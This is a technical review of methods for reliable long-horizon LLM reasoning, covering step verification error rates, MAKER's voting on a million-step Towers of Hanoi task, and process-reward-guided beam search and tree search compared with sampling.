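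The figure of 30 calls for three steps at 10% assumes a perfect check. Suppose instead that the check wrongly accepts 5% of bad steps and wrongly rejects 20% of good ones. Out of 1,000 tries at a step:

- 100 are good, and the check accepts 80 of them
- 900 are bad, and the check accepts 45 of them

The check accepts 125 of every 1,000 tries, or one in eight, so three steps take 24 calls on average. A perfect check would require more calls because it would reject the bad steps that this one accepts. Of the 125 accepted steps, 80 are good (64%), so the chance that all three are good is 0.64^3, or about 26%.

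If the finished answer can be tested reliably, the procedure can start again whenever it fails the test. It then needs about 92 calls on average to produce a correct answer, assuming that the check accepts steps at the same rate after an error as before it. That is three times as many as with a perfect check, but still far fewer than 1,000. Without a final test, the procedure returns a wrong answer about three times out of four.

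More retries do not change the share of bad steps among the accepted ones, just as more attempts could not lift the ceiling for whole answers. A better check does help. One way to get one is to ask for a second verdict on every step that passes the first, and to keep the step only if both accept it:

| Check | Calls that write | Verdicts | Chance that all three steps are right |
|---|---|---|---|
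| Perfect | 30 | 30 | 100% |
| One faulty verdict | 24 | 24 | 26% |
| Two faulty verdicts, both must accept | 45 | 51 | 90% |

The second verdict doubles the total from 48 calls to 96 and more than triples the success rate. This calculation assumes that the two verdicts make mistakes independently. Some wrong answers fooled most of Iyengar's AI judges, which suggests that verdicts often share mistakes. When they do, a second verdict helps little.

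A faulty check also becomes less adequate as the task gets longer. With one faulty verdict per try, a task of ten steps needs about 6,900 calls per right answer, compared with 100 for a perfect check and ten billion for sampling. The cost still multiplies with depth, although by a smaller factor at each step. Liu and colleagues give the exact requirement. To guarantee that every step is right with probability 1 − δ, however many retries the procedure may use, the share of bad steps among those accepted must stay below:

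1 − (1 − δ)^(1/d)

For a 90% overall success rate, each accepted step can be wrong at most about 3.5% of the time with three steps and 0.1% with a hundred. These limits guarantee that rate in the worst case, but a system that can repair its errors later may manage with a weaker check.

If the check meets this standard, the average number of tries grows only in proportion to the number of steps. In one of their examples, a task has 100 steps, the check rejects half of all tries, and at most one accepted step in 5,000 is wrong. With a limit of 12 tries per step, the procedure succeeds more than 95% of the time and uses fewer than 200 tries on average.

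Such accurate checking may itself take more computation as the task grows. Liu and colleagues show that requiring several independent verdicts to all approve a step eventually rejects too many good steps, so the total computation grows faster than when a majority is enough. With a majority, it grows roughly as d × log d, provided that each verdict is right more often than wrong on both good and bad steps. Systems can also check a step by having the model attempt it several times and taking a vote, as MAKER does.

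Their own experiments do not test these savings. The two mathematics problems in each pair were unrelated, and the procedure checked whole answers rather than steps. The main score also counted a correct answer to the second problem even when the first was wrong.

The timing of a check matters too. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, consider a score that arrives one step late, and so depends on the previous choice but not on the current one. A procedure that only moves forward gets no benefit from this score, because every candidate for the next step receives the same value, but a procedure that can go back and erase a step can use it. Their method, VGB, moves forward or backward at random, with probabilities that depend on the model and the score. They prove that, for a broad class of scoring errors, going back stops small errors from building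 up as the answer gets longer. This matters in practice because scores learned from examples usually contain errors.

### How real errors differ from the model

*The Horizon Gap* (2026) reviews long tasks for AI agents, which are models that act through tools over many steps. It treats independent errors at a constant rate as a useful starting assumption, not an established law. Outcomes tend to be either fine or disastrous, and researchers cannot yet reliably predict which.

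One reason is that errors can lead to more errors. When Sinha and colleagues put mistakes into a model's record of its earlier turns, it made more mistakes at turn 100 than with a clean record. Larger models did not avoid this effect, but models that reasoned before answering largely did. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports a similar pattern within written reasoning. Models made an error on 3.1% of steps after a correct step and on 8.9% of steps after an error.

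If the average error rate stays the same, this kind of clustering makes a flawless attempt more likely, because more of the errors fall in attempts that have already failed. With the rates from *The Deterministic Horizon*, a run of 100 steps has about a 4.3% chance of containing no errors, versus 3.5% if errors were independent at the same average rate. This difference is small compared with the effect of the error rate itself.

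Errors do more damage when they always occur at the same place. *LEAD* (2026) reports that OpenAI's o4-mini had an error rate of at most 8% at every step of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, even in fairly large versions. In Checkers Jumping, where pieces of two colours have to swap sides, most steps were almost free of errors, but a few had error rates above 50%. GPT-5.2 had the same trouble with a larger version. An average error rate hides this difference. Repeating a hard step works if a check can recognise the occasional right attempt, but a vote among the attempts tends to choose the usual mistake. The hard steps differed from model to model, so giving such a step to another model may help.

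The formula also changes when several routes lead to the answer. If ten separate routes each have a one-in-a-thousand chance, sampling needs about 100 attempts instead of 1,000. When several moves work at the same step, the step's success probability, p, already includes them. If 5 of 50 possible moves keep the puzzle solvable and the model picks at random, p is 10%, not 2%. Counting only the steps of one published solution can make a problem look much harder to solve by sampling than it is.

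Finally, a model may correct its own errors. If it makes an error on 1% of steps but corrects 90% of those errors before they do harm, the effective error rate is 0.1%, and the task length at which it has an even chance of success rises from 69 steps to 693. Nadgir and colleagues saw this kind of correction in a small model they had trained to write out the current equation after every operation. When they inserted an unnecessary instruction to add 5 to both sides, the model subtracted 5 in the next step. But when the model wrote an equation incorrectly, it tended to carry the error into everything that followed, and such errors harmed it more than they harmed models that wrote the equation less often.

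Agents often miss the chance to recover from an error. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had Claude read the logs of 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents and trace each failure to its origin. The median original fault came 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the final failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Because the sample contains only failures, it cannot show how often agents repair their mistakes. It does suggest that evidence in the log works as a step check only if something compares it with the step and changes what happens next.

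Going back and retrying would not always have helped either. Returning the agent to its state just before the fault would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs, but in 56 the fault was in a plan or rule that the agent would have followed again. The sum formula assumes that each retry has a fresh chance of success, which in these runs would have required changing the plan or the instructions.

### Long problems in a single run

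Recent models can solve long problems without an external program to split them up. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The model had worked on roughly 4,000 problems, and most results averaged about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking compute, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most came from a single prompt to a single agent.

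These results would be very surprising if every line of a proof were a separate chance to fail. A proof with 500 necessary inferences, each 99% likely to be right, would succeed in about one attempt out of 150. At 90% per inference, success would be practically impossible. The model must either make most of its inferences far more reliably than that or find and correct its mistakes during the run, and several hours of computation leave plenty of time for correction. The model can try ideas, test them and abandon them, all from a single prompt, so one run may contain a guided search.

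The cost of an earlier release supports the same conclusion. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that the tokens needed to find solutions to ten open problems cost roughly $2,000, or about $200 per problem. If each solution had required three correct choices, each with a 10% chance, and the model had started over after every failure, it would have needed an average of 1,000 runs per problem, at 20 cents a run. That is very little for a long mathematical argument, so the model probably did not find the solutions this way.

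Depth in the formulas therefore means the number of decisions a model cannot make reliably, not the number of lines in its reasoning. The same proof may have a depth of 5 for one model and 1 for a stronger model. For three hours of reasoning, the relevant counts are how many times the model had to find something it would usually miss and how many of those discoveries it could confirm before continuing.

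This also affects where to split a task. Suppose a problem has 100 steps, of which 97 have a 99.9% chance of success and three have a 10% chance. Sampling whole solutions takes about 1,100 attempts on average, while writing and checking each step in a separate call takes about 127 calls. If the hard steps are evenly spread and each call covers one of them along with about 32 easy ones, the average falls to 31 calls, with checks at three points instead of 100. Splitting the task this way requires knowing where the hard steps are, and the results for Checkers Jumping suggest that their location depends on the model.

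## Voting on every step of a million-step task

If a step can't be checked directly, a procedure can request it several times and keep the most common answer. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used this kind of voting in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. Their system, MAKER, completed a puzzle of 1,048,575 moves, making it the first to carry out more than a million language model steps without an error.

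The puzzle is Towers of Hanoi, which has three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the whole stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2^D − 1 moves, so ten disks take 1,023 moves and twenty take 1,048,575.

### One move per call

An ordinary program runs MAKER and keeps track of the position. Each call gives the model the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position, but no earlier history. The model has to reply with the next move and the position that results from it. The strategy has two rules:

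- If the previous move did not involve disk 1, the smallest, move disk 1 one peg clockwise.
- If it did, make the only legal move that leaves disk 1 where it is.

For each move, the program does the following:

1. It sends the same prompt several times.
2. It discards overlong or misformatted replies and asks for replacements.
3. It counts the remaining replies, treating two as the same only if they match exactly.
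4. It stops when one answer is r votes ahead of every other.
5. It puts the winning position into the prompt for the next move.

A prompt this short contains no record of the model's earlier mistakes, and Sinha and colleagues found that such a record leads to more mistakes. But MAKER never revisits a step, so if a wrong position wins a vote, every later call builds on it.

### How large the margin has to be

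Suppose each reply is right with probability p, and make the pessimistic assumption that all the wrong replies agree with one another. The right answer's lead then goes up by one with probability p and down by one with probability 1 − p, until it reaches r or −r. The chance that the right answer wins is:

chance that the vote is right = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^r)

To see why, take any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins, and swap the right and wrong votes. In the new sequence, the wrong answer wins by r votes, so this sequence is ((1 − p)/p)^r times as likely as the original.

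The whole task succeeds only if all d votes are right, so its chance of success is the formula above raised to the power d. For a target chance t, the margin must be at least:

r = ln(t^(−1/d) − 1) / ln((1 − p)/p)

The program rounds this up to a whole number. For long tasks, the margin grows in proportion to ln d. When p is 99.9%, a task a thousand times longer needs a margin only about one vote larger.

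The lead grows by 2p − 1 per reply on average, so a vote takes about r / (2p − 1) replies. The total is therefore:

calls = d × r / (2p − 1)

Since r grows as ln d, the number of calls grows as d × ln d. For the twenty-disk puzzle with p at 99.9%, the formulas give:

| Margin (r) | Chance of a wrong vote on one move | Chance that every move is right | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 10^456 | 1.05 million |
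| 2 | 1 in a million | 35% | 2.10 million |
| 3 | 1 in a billion | 99.9% | 3.15 million |

A target of 95% therefore requires a margin of three. With a margin of one, the first reply wins, so that row also gives the chance that a single unbroken run would succeed at the same accuracy. Tripling the number of calls takes the task from practically impossible to almost certain. With a perfect check on each move, the task would take about 1.05 million calls, so voting requires three times as many.

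Less accurate models need larger margins. With p at 99%, the margin is four and the total is 4.3 million calls. At 90%, the margin is eight and the total is 10.5 million. At 60%, the margin is 42 and the total is 220 million.

Models that write the whole solution in one reply fail much earlier than they would if every move were 99.9% accurate. At that rate, a run would get through the 511 moves of the nine-disk puzzle about 60% of the time. But the reasoning models in an earlier test by Apple failed completely beyond about eight disks, according to *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), an account of MAKER by Cognizant, where most of its developers work. These were different models, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that short prompts also make each move more accurate. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) gave models an explicit algorithm for a ten-disk puzzle and found that accuracy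 fell with the number of moves in the way that many small random errors would produce, which suggests that the failures come from accumulated slips.

### How many moves to put in one call

A call could also write several moves before the program takes a vote. If it writes m moves, all of them are right with probability p^m, so replies agree less often as m grows. Meyerson and colleagues assume that the cost of a reply is proportional to the number of moves in it. If c is the cost of writing one move, the total is about:

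cost = c × d × r / (p^(m−1) × (2p − 1))

The amount of text grows exponentially with m, but slowly at first when the model is accurate. With p at 99.9% and the margin still at three, ten moves per call would increase the amount of text by only 1%, and a hundred would increase it by 10%. A thousand would multiply it by 2.7, and ten thousand by about 22,000.

The formula alone therefore gives little reason to limit each call to one move. Ten moves per call would take about 318,000 calls instead of 3.15 million, for almost the same amount of output. A higher p could justify the finer split, since the formula assumes that a model is just as accurate on the tenth move of a reply as on the first. *LEAD* compared single-move calls with calls in which the model wrote as many moves as it could before restarting from the latest position. Single moves generally worked better, but GPT-5.2 did better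 with longer stretches on larger puzzles.

Planning in smaller steps does not always help either. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026) tested models that answer questions by calling data tools. Models that planned one call at a time were no more accurate overall than models that wrote a full plan and revised it when something went wrong, and they used far more tokens.

### The million-move run

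Meyerson and colleagues first estimated each model's accuracy on a sample of moves. They knew the right answer to each because the strategy determines every move. Error rates stayed roughly constant as the number of disks increased, so they could use the formulas to predict the cost of solving the full puzzle.

The best model has a low cost per correct step, which depends on both its price and its accuracy. Among the commercial models compared in "Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors", gpt-4.1-nano had the lowest price per token and o3-mini made the fewest errors, but gpt-4.1-mini had by far the lowest projected total cost. The open-weight gpt-oss-20B was projected to cost even less, but the paper used gpt-4.1-mini because OpenAI's service was more reliable than the one hosting the open model, which mattered over millions of calls. More expensive reasoning models would have cost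 more even if they never made an error.

The program sampled the first reply for each move at temperature zero and the others at 0.1. With a required lead of three votes, it completed the puzzle without an error. The first three rounds of voting settled the vast majority of moves, and the number still undecided then fell exponentially. A simpler rule, accepting the first answer to receive three votes, would also have given the correct move every time.

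Step 10,241 was much harder than the rest and took 18 rounds. The right move was to take disk 2 from the third peg and put it on disk 13, the only disk on the second peg. The prompt lists the disks on each peg from bottom to top, and the third peg's list began with 14 and ended with 2. In the wrong replies printed in the paper, the model mistook 14 for the top disk and moved disk 13 onto that peg. Some of these replies put 13 at the start of the list and others at the end, which split the wrong votes between two answers. Extra samples drawn after the decision increased the right answer's lead.

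### What the discarding rule adds

MAKER discards any reply longer than 750 tokens. In the experiment, about 10% of replies beyond roughly 700 tokens were wrong, compared with about 0.1% of shorter ones. In one long reply, the model incorrectly treated moving disk 2 from underneath disk 1 as legal. It then identified three legal moves where the strategy should allow only one, and kept generating contradictory reasoning until it reached the 2,048-token limit.

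The program also discards replies in the wrong format instead of trying to repair them. Its format check is also a simple step check, because it rejects any new position in which the model has lost or duplicated one of the twenty disks.

Long replies were rare, so discarding them hardly changed the average error rate and did not change the required margin. The main benefit was that errors fell on the same move less often. If errors were independent and occurred once in a thousand replies, the first two votes would both be wrong on only about one move in the whole puzzle. With long replies allowed, this happened much more often, especially when a program repaired badly formatted answers instead of discarding them.

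### Moves that the model usually gets wrong

MAKER's margin depends on the model's average accuracy across steps, but one bad step can make the whole run fail. If the model is right 60% of the time on a single move, a margin of three votes chooses the wrong answer 23% of the time, however accurate the model is on other moves. If it is right 40% of the time and the wrong replies all agree, the vote fails 77% of the time, and a larger margin makes failure more likely. If the wrong replies differ from one another, the right one only has to be the most common, as in a vote on whole answers.

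A rule that tests the answer has no such requirement. For example, a short program that checks moves against the puzzle's rules could have rejected the illegal moves at step 10,241, even if most replies had agreed on one of them. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) describes MAKER's votes as "stochastic redundancy", in contrast to the deterministic checks in its own theory.

Checkers Jumping, the puzzle in which two colours of checkers swap sides, shows how much this matters, because models usually get a few of its moves wrong. *LEAD* gave models the strategy and applied MAKER's voting rule, with the same margin of three:

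| Checkers of each colour | Moves | o4-mini with a vote on each move | o4-mini with LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 143 | 76% | 100% |
| 12 | 168 | 16% | 56% |
| 13 | 195 | 0% | 76% |

Voting failed on a task of 195 moves, although it had succeeded on one of more than a million. Length was not the main problem, since voting with GPT-5.2 solved the puzzle every time for 14 checkers of each colour, never for 15, and 96% of the time for 16.

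The LEAD method first asks for several independent answers and accepts the move if they all agree. If they differ, the model writes out the next eight moves from the current position, and does the same from the previous one. The program discards any sequence that contradicts the moves already made, then takes a vote on the next move. Starting earlier can help a lot. On GPT-5.2's hardest move in the 15-checker puzzle, the model was right half the time when its reply began at that move and every time when it began two moves earlier. But LEAD uses more tokens. With 13 checkers of each colour, o4-mini used about 7.0 million tokens per solution, compared with 1.5 million for voting on single moves.

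The comparison used MAKER's voting rule without its discarding rule, so it may be unfair to MAKER as a whole. On the hardest moves that *LEAD* examined, o4-mini's main error was leaving a red checker out of a long row, and GPT-5.2's was adding an extra blue one. MAKER's format check counts the disks, and a similar check that counted the checkers would have caught both errors.

### A known plan and a ready-made split

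Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy, defined what counted as a step and specified what information each call should pass on. The model had to follow instructions a million times, but it never had to work out how to solve the puzzle. They did this to separate what they call execution from insight, and they note that models usually suggest the same strategy when asked for one. Cognizant likewise describes the achievement as "flawless execution of a known plan", and names planning and idea generation as the next step.

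A short program can solve Towers of Hanoi without a language model, which is an obvious objection to the experiment. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that they were testing whether models can carry out very long procedures. This is a fair defence of the experiment, although nobody would use MAKER for this puzzle. To the objection that real tasks usually tolerate a few errors, they reply that some safety-critical systems do not, and that allowing no errors forces researchers to deal with rare ones they might otherwise overlook.

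They also tried a version in which the model itself chooses how to split the task. To multiply two large numbers, some calls propose ways to divide the problem into two simpler ones and combine the results. Other calls vote on the proposals. The process repeats on each part, up to a fixed depth. With gpt-4.1-mini and enough votes, this version solved all the problems with two five-digit numbers and 95% of those with two six-digit numbers. This is evidence that voting can help with choosing a split as well as carrying it out. But multiplication has well-known methods for dividing the work, which the model has probably seen many times.

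Finding a useful split is harder when a task has no standard method. In *Solver-Aware Decompositions for Programming-by-Example* (2026), models had to write short programs from example inputs and outputs. They either wrote the program directly or predicted an intermediate result, wrote code to produce it and continued from there. Llama-3.1-8B solved five of 200 tasks with the first method and 15 with the second. None of the three fairly small models solved more than 10% with either method. They had one attempt per prompt and no vote, so the experiment does not show how well MAKER's approach would do on these tasks.

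*The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the company Lyzr, applies a similar idea to business work. One component splits a task into small actions, several different models attempt each action, and the system returns an answer from the largest group of similar replies. The paper reports a 14,700-fold improvement in reliability across financial documents, customer support and contracts. This figure equals the ratio between the 5% error rate that the paper's calculation assumes for one cheap model and the target of 3.4 errors per million actions. Measuring such a low error rate directly would require millions of actions with known answers. The calculation also assumes that models make errors independently and rarely agree on the same wrong answer.

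Even reliable voting on one step can produce a wrong answer if an earlier step was wrong. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) studies a five-step tax task in which a wrong classification can mislead the decisions about jurisdiction, rate, exemption and who must account for the tax. If every voter starts from the same wrong classification, they may all agree on the wrong rate.

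### Passing the state from one call to the next

MAKER's program copies the position that wins each vote into the next prompt, so the model doesn't have to keep track of it. Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, left that job to the model. They asked gpt-oss-120b to compute MD5, a standard function that turns a text into a 128-bit code, through a sequence of 196 tool calls. The model had to make the calls in the right order and carry four large numbers forward from each call to the next.

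When exact tools did the arithmetic, 34 runs on one provider's service produced a code, and 21 of those codes were correct. Another 71 runs there produced no code, though some were development runs that the researchers had stopped. In a harder version, a second copy of the model did the arithmetic, and the system voted among three answers to each calculation. Voting corrected most arithmetic slips. Runs failed overwhelmingly because the first model carried a number forward incorrectly, and correcting every calculation did not make those runs succeed. In MAKER, the vote covers the new position as well as the move, and the program does the copying.

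Open-ended research is harder to divide in this way because it has no complete, compact position to pass on, whereas in Towers of Hanoi the next call needs only the positions of twenty disks and the previous move. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (He, 2026) examined 550 cases in which an agent's search returned a single result. The agent mentioned or used that result in its next turn only about 57% of the time. After also allowing for misunderstood instructions between agents, the paper estimates that each extra layer of agents keeps only about 54% of the findings that would otherwise reach the final answer. The real loss could be smaller, because agents may have ignored some results that were useless.

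## Searching partial solutions with a learned score

MAKER can vote on a move because correct replies match exactly, but correct steps in ordinary mathematical reasoning rarely do. One correct attempt may begin by naming an unknown and another by listing cases. Searches over such steps usually use a process reward model, a trained model that takes a question and an unfinished solution and returns a score, typically between 0 and 1. An outcome reward model scores only finished solutions.

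### What the score means

The meaning of the score depends on the training data. If people have marked each step as right or wrong, the scorer learns to predict whether the latest step is correct. Alternatively, a language model can finish the solution many times from the same point, and a scorer trained on how often it gets the right answer learns to estimate the chance of success from there. The two scorers can disagree about a correct step that leads to a dead end, such as 4 + 9 = 13 in the Game of 24 example. The first should give it a high score, and the second a score near zero.

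Snell, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally Can Be More Effective Than Scaling Parameters*, used the second method with PaLM 2, a Google model. They generated 16 solutions to each training question and had the model complete each one 16 times from the end of every step. If four of the 16 completions were right, the target score for that step was 0.25. They had first trained a scorer on public human labels, but even simple sampling could exploit it. They suspect the labelled solutions, written by GPT-4, differed too much from PaLM 2's.

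This method needs no human labels, but it takes a lot of computation. With 12,000 training questions and ten steps per solution, it would require about 31 million completions. The targets are also noisy. If the model succeeds 5% of the time from a given step, all 16 completions will fail 44% of the time, making the target zero. A wrong step can also get a high target if the model often corrects the mistake later or reaches the right number by luck.

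A solution with ten steps has ten scores, so a program that compares whole solutions needs a rule for combining them. In *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025) tried six rules for best-of-n, which samples n complete attempts and returns the one with the highest combined score. With eight attempts per problem, using the last score, the lowest, the average or the product gave a mean accuracy of 72.0% to 72.7%. The sum, which favours long solutions, gave 67.6%, and the highest score, which ignores every step but one, gave 68.8%. Both were worse than a simple vote, which gave 71.4%.

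### Beam search and its bill

Beam search works like the Game of 24 search described earlier, with a learned score in place of the model's verdicts. In each round, the model writes several continuations of each surviving partial solution, the scorer rates them, and the program keeps the highest-scoring few. The number it keeps is the width of the beam. At the end, the program returns the best finished solution.

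Take a beam of width four, with four continuations for each survivor and ten steps. Programs often sample 16 first steps, so that every round has the same size. Each round then takes 16 calls to write steps and 16 to score them, and ten rounds take 320 calls. (If the first round had only four candidates, the total would be 296.) Sixteen complete attempts at the same problem contain just as many steps:

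| | Beam search | 16 complete attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Calls that write | 160 | 16 |
| Calls that score | 160 | 16 |
| Steps written | 160 | 160 |
| Steps the scorer reads | 880 | 160 |
| Finished solutions | 4 | 16 |

Beam search therefore uses ten times as many calls to generate the same amount of text. The scorer processes more text because it starts again from the first step each time, although software can avoid much of this by reusing computation for shared beginnings.

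### How pruning loses the right answer

Unlike independent sampling, beam search can discard every partial solution that leads to the answer. This risk grows with the number of rounds. If the search has a 95% chance of keeping a good partial solution in each round, it has only about a 60% chance of keeping one through ten rounds. With a 99% chance per round, that rises to about 90%.

Considering more candidates can make this worse. Suppose that 10% of the possible next steps are good and score 0.8, another 5% are bad but score 0.9, and the rest score 0.3. The search keeps the top four:

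| Candidates | Chance that at least one is good | Chance that the search keeps a good one |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 81% | 81% |
| 64 | 99.9% | 60% |
| 256 | almost 100% | 0.1% |

A set of 16 candidates rarely includes four overrated ones, so at least one good candidate is usually kept. With 256 candidates, about 13 are overrated, and they fill all four places. Keeping a quarter of the candidates instead of four would solve the problem in this example, but each later round would require more computation.

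The search depends on the order of the scores, not their accuracy as probabilities. A scorer is calibrated if, for example, 70% of the partial solutions it scores at 0.7 go on to succeed. A scorer that gives every partial solution the model's average success rate on that problem is perfectly calibrated, but the search has to choose at random because all the candidates in each round get the same score. If a scorer instead gives each partial solution half its true chance of success, it still ranks the candidates perfectly, even though it is badly calibrated.

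Other methods, such as greedy best-first search, need more than a good ranking within each round. Greedy best-first search always extends the unfinished solution with the highest score, whatever its length, so the scores of short and long solutions have to be comparable. When Cinquin and colleagues tried it, mean accuracy was 46.0%, and only 53% of the searches reached an answer.

### Monte Carlo tree search

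Monte Carlo tree search, which became well known through programs that play Go, doesn't commit itself round by round. It builds a tree of partial solutions by repeating four operations:

1. Select: starting from the question, follow the most promising branch at each fork until reaching the edge of the tree.
2. Expand: have the model write several possible next steps from there.
3. Evaluate: finish the solution from one of the new steps and score the result, or use a scorer's estimate for the unfinished solution.
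4. Update: add the result to the running average of every branch on the path back to the question.

A common selection rule chooses the branch with the highest value of:

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + V)

Q is the branch's average result so far, P is the probability the model gives that step, N is the number of visits to the fork, V is the number of visits to the branch, and c is a constant. The second term is larger for branches with few visits. Suppose c is 1 and P is 0.5 for each of two branches. If the search has visited the first branch eight times with an average of 0.6 and the second once with a result of 0.5, the formula gives 0.77 for the first and 1.25 for the second. The search therefore tries the second again despite its lower average.

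A branch with a poor early score can therefore recover, which isn't possible in beam search. However, many of the solutions the search generates serve only to evaluate a branch, and the search is hard to run in parallel because each selection depends on earlier results. The same algorithm can search over complete, tested programs instead of unfinished text.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Parallel Monte Carlo Tree Search for Efficient Test-time Compute Scaling*, try to limit computation by stopping hopeless searches. They multiply the step scores, so a solution's overall score can never rise as it gets longer. If every unfinished solution in the tree is already below the acceptance threshold, no continuation can pass. This strict rule stopped only about 5% of searches on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, so they relaxed it by ignoring branches whose first step had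 scored badly. Together with parallel search and better scheduling, the relaxed rule reduced 99th-percentile response time by a factor of up to 2.83, without loss of accuracy. It also brings back some of the risk of pruning, because it can abandon a problem over a misleading first score.

### An early lead on medium questions

In a 2024 paper, Snell and colleagues compared beam search with best-of-n on 500 competition mathematics questions, using the same scorer for both. Their version of best-of-n added up the scores of all attempts that gave the same answer and returned the answer with the highest total. They matched the methods by the number of solutions in progress, so a beam search with 16 candidates per round counted the same as 16 complete attempts. Many later papers build on these results, although the PaLM 2 model was much weaker than current models.

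Beam search was more accurate than best-of-n at small budgets, but its lead shrank as the budget increased, and at the largest budgets it was less accurate. When the program wrote up to three more steps before scoring each candidate, accuracy was generally lower than with the other methods at the same total budget.

The result also depended on difficulty. They sorted the questions into five groups according to how often the model answered them correctly in 2,048 attempts:

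| Questions | Beam search compared with best-of-n |
|---|---|
| Two easiest groups | Got worse as the budget grew, while best-of-n did not |
| Third and fourth groups | Consistently better |
| Hardest group | Neither made meaningful progress |

On easy questions, most partial solutions are good, so choosing among them gains little. A stronger search mainly finds text that the scorer scores too highly. Some searches produced repetitive steps with almost no content, or solutions of only one or two steps. On medium questions, good partial solutions are scarce but do occur, so selecting them is worthwhile. On the hardest questions, the model almost never wrote a useful step.

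Choosing the better method for each level of difficulty roughly matched best-of-n with as little as a quarter of the computation, for instance 16 solutions instead of 64. But this does not count the 2,048 attempts used to estimate each question's difficulty. There would be a net saving only if difficulty could be estimated with much less computation.

### Losing the lead as samples grow

Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, looked for the point where sampling overtakes beam search. They tested Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and on MATH-500. They used two scorers, one that estimated the chance of eventual success and one that rated the correctness of each step. They compared searches that produced 1 to 32 complete solutions with the same number of independent attempts. They measured coverage,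 which counts a problem as solved if at least one solution is correct.

Search was well ahead of sampling with a single finished solution. On GSM8K, search with the step-correctness scorer led by more than 20 points at one solution, but was behind at 16 and trailed by about 5 points at 32. On MATH-500, sampling overtook search with the other scorer at four solutions and led by about 20 points at 32.

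The table gives the difference in coverage between search and sampling for DeepSeekMath on MATH-500, in percentage points. A positive number means that search did better:

| Difficulty level | Success estimate, 1 solution | Success estimate, 32 solutions | Step correctness, 1 solution | Step correctness, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| 2 | +23.0 | −6.0 | +18.9 | −24.4 |
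| 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| 5 (hardest) | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |

The comparison gave search an advantage. For every solution it kept, the program generated eight candidates at each step, so a search that finished 32 solutions considered 256 candidates per round, while sampling wrote only 32 solutions. Search's early lead is therefore partly due to having eight times as many candidates, and it later fell behind sampling despite generating roughly eight times as much text.

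Coverage, however, favours sampling. It counts a question as solved if any attempt is correct, even one that a user without a checker might never find, and it ignores any benefit from search narrowing the choice. This probably explains why the losses grew with difficulty, while Snell and colleagues, who measured the accuracy of the selected answer, found that search did best on fairly hard questions. Large losses are also less likely on easy questions because both methods solve most of them. The results of Yu and colleagues therefore apply most directly to proofs and well-tested code, where a program can identify the correct attempt.

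To find the cause, they had the model complete the candidates several times for each failed search with the scorer that estimates success, checking which could still lead to the right answer. In 77% to 89% of these failures, depending on the model and the problems, the search had generated at least one usable beginning at some step and then dropped all such beginnings. Generating more candidates helped little and sometimes made the selection worse, as in the example with 256 candidates.

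When the training data left out the hardest level of MATH, the deficit on those problems at 32 solutions rose from 23.9 to 32.8 points. This is a serious weakness because people are most likely to want a search on problems harder than those in the training data.

### Search and sampling with the same scorer

Part of what looks like a benefit of search may come from the scorer, which can also choose among complete attempts. Cinquin and colleagues separated the two by giving both methods the same scorer, on 23 sets of mathematics problems. The language model was Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct:

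| Method | Mean accuracy | Tokens written, in millions |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 8 | 72.7% | 82 |
| Vote among 8 | 71.4% | 82 |
| Beam search, width 4 | 71.9% | 210 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2% | 894 |

The differences between best-of-8 and the two searches were not statistically significant, but beam search generated 2.6 times as much text as sampling, and Monte Carlo tree search generated 11 times as much. Coverage over the eight attempts was 79.8%, so a better scorer could have gained about seven points without any search.

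Monte Carlo tree search's low average comes from one benchmark, a set of multiple-choice science questions on which it scored 31.7% and best-of-8 sampling scored 74.0%. On the other 22 benchmarks, tree search averaged 73.0% and best-of-8 averaged 72.6%. Tree search is therefore about as accurate as sampling on those benchmarks, but it still uses far more compute.

The scorer was less reliable earlier in a solution. The correlation between its score and the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end of a solution, but only about 0.37 ten steps before the end. Beam search has to rely on the early scores, whereas best-of-n can use the later ones. This version of Monte Carlo tree search used only the scores of finished solutions, which may be why it had the best average rank of the searches. The correlation was also higher on the two kinds of problems included in the scorer's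 training than on the others.

*Entropy-Gated Branching for Efficient Test-Time Reasoning* (Li, Callanan and colleagues, 2025) reports more favourable results. It compares a beam search with four survivors and four continuations each, as in the example above, with a vote among 16 attempts. Beam search was more accurate in 17 of the 30 combinations of six small models and five question sets, less accurate in ten and equal in three. It was more accurate with all six models on GSM8K, which was part of the scorer's training data, but with only one of the six on the harder of two sets of finance exam questions.

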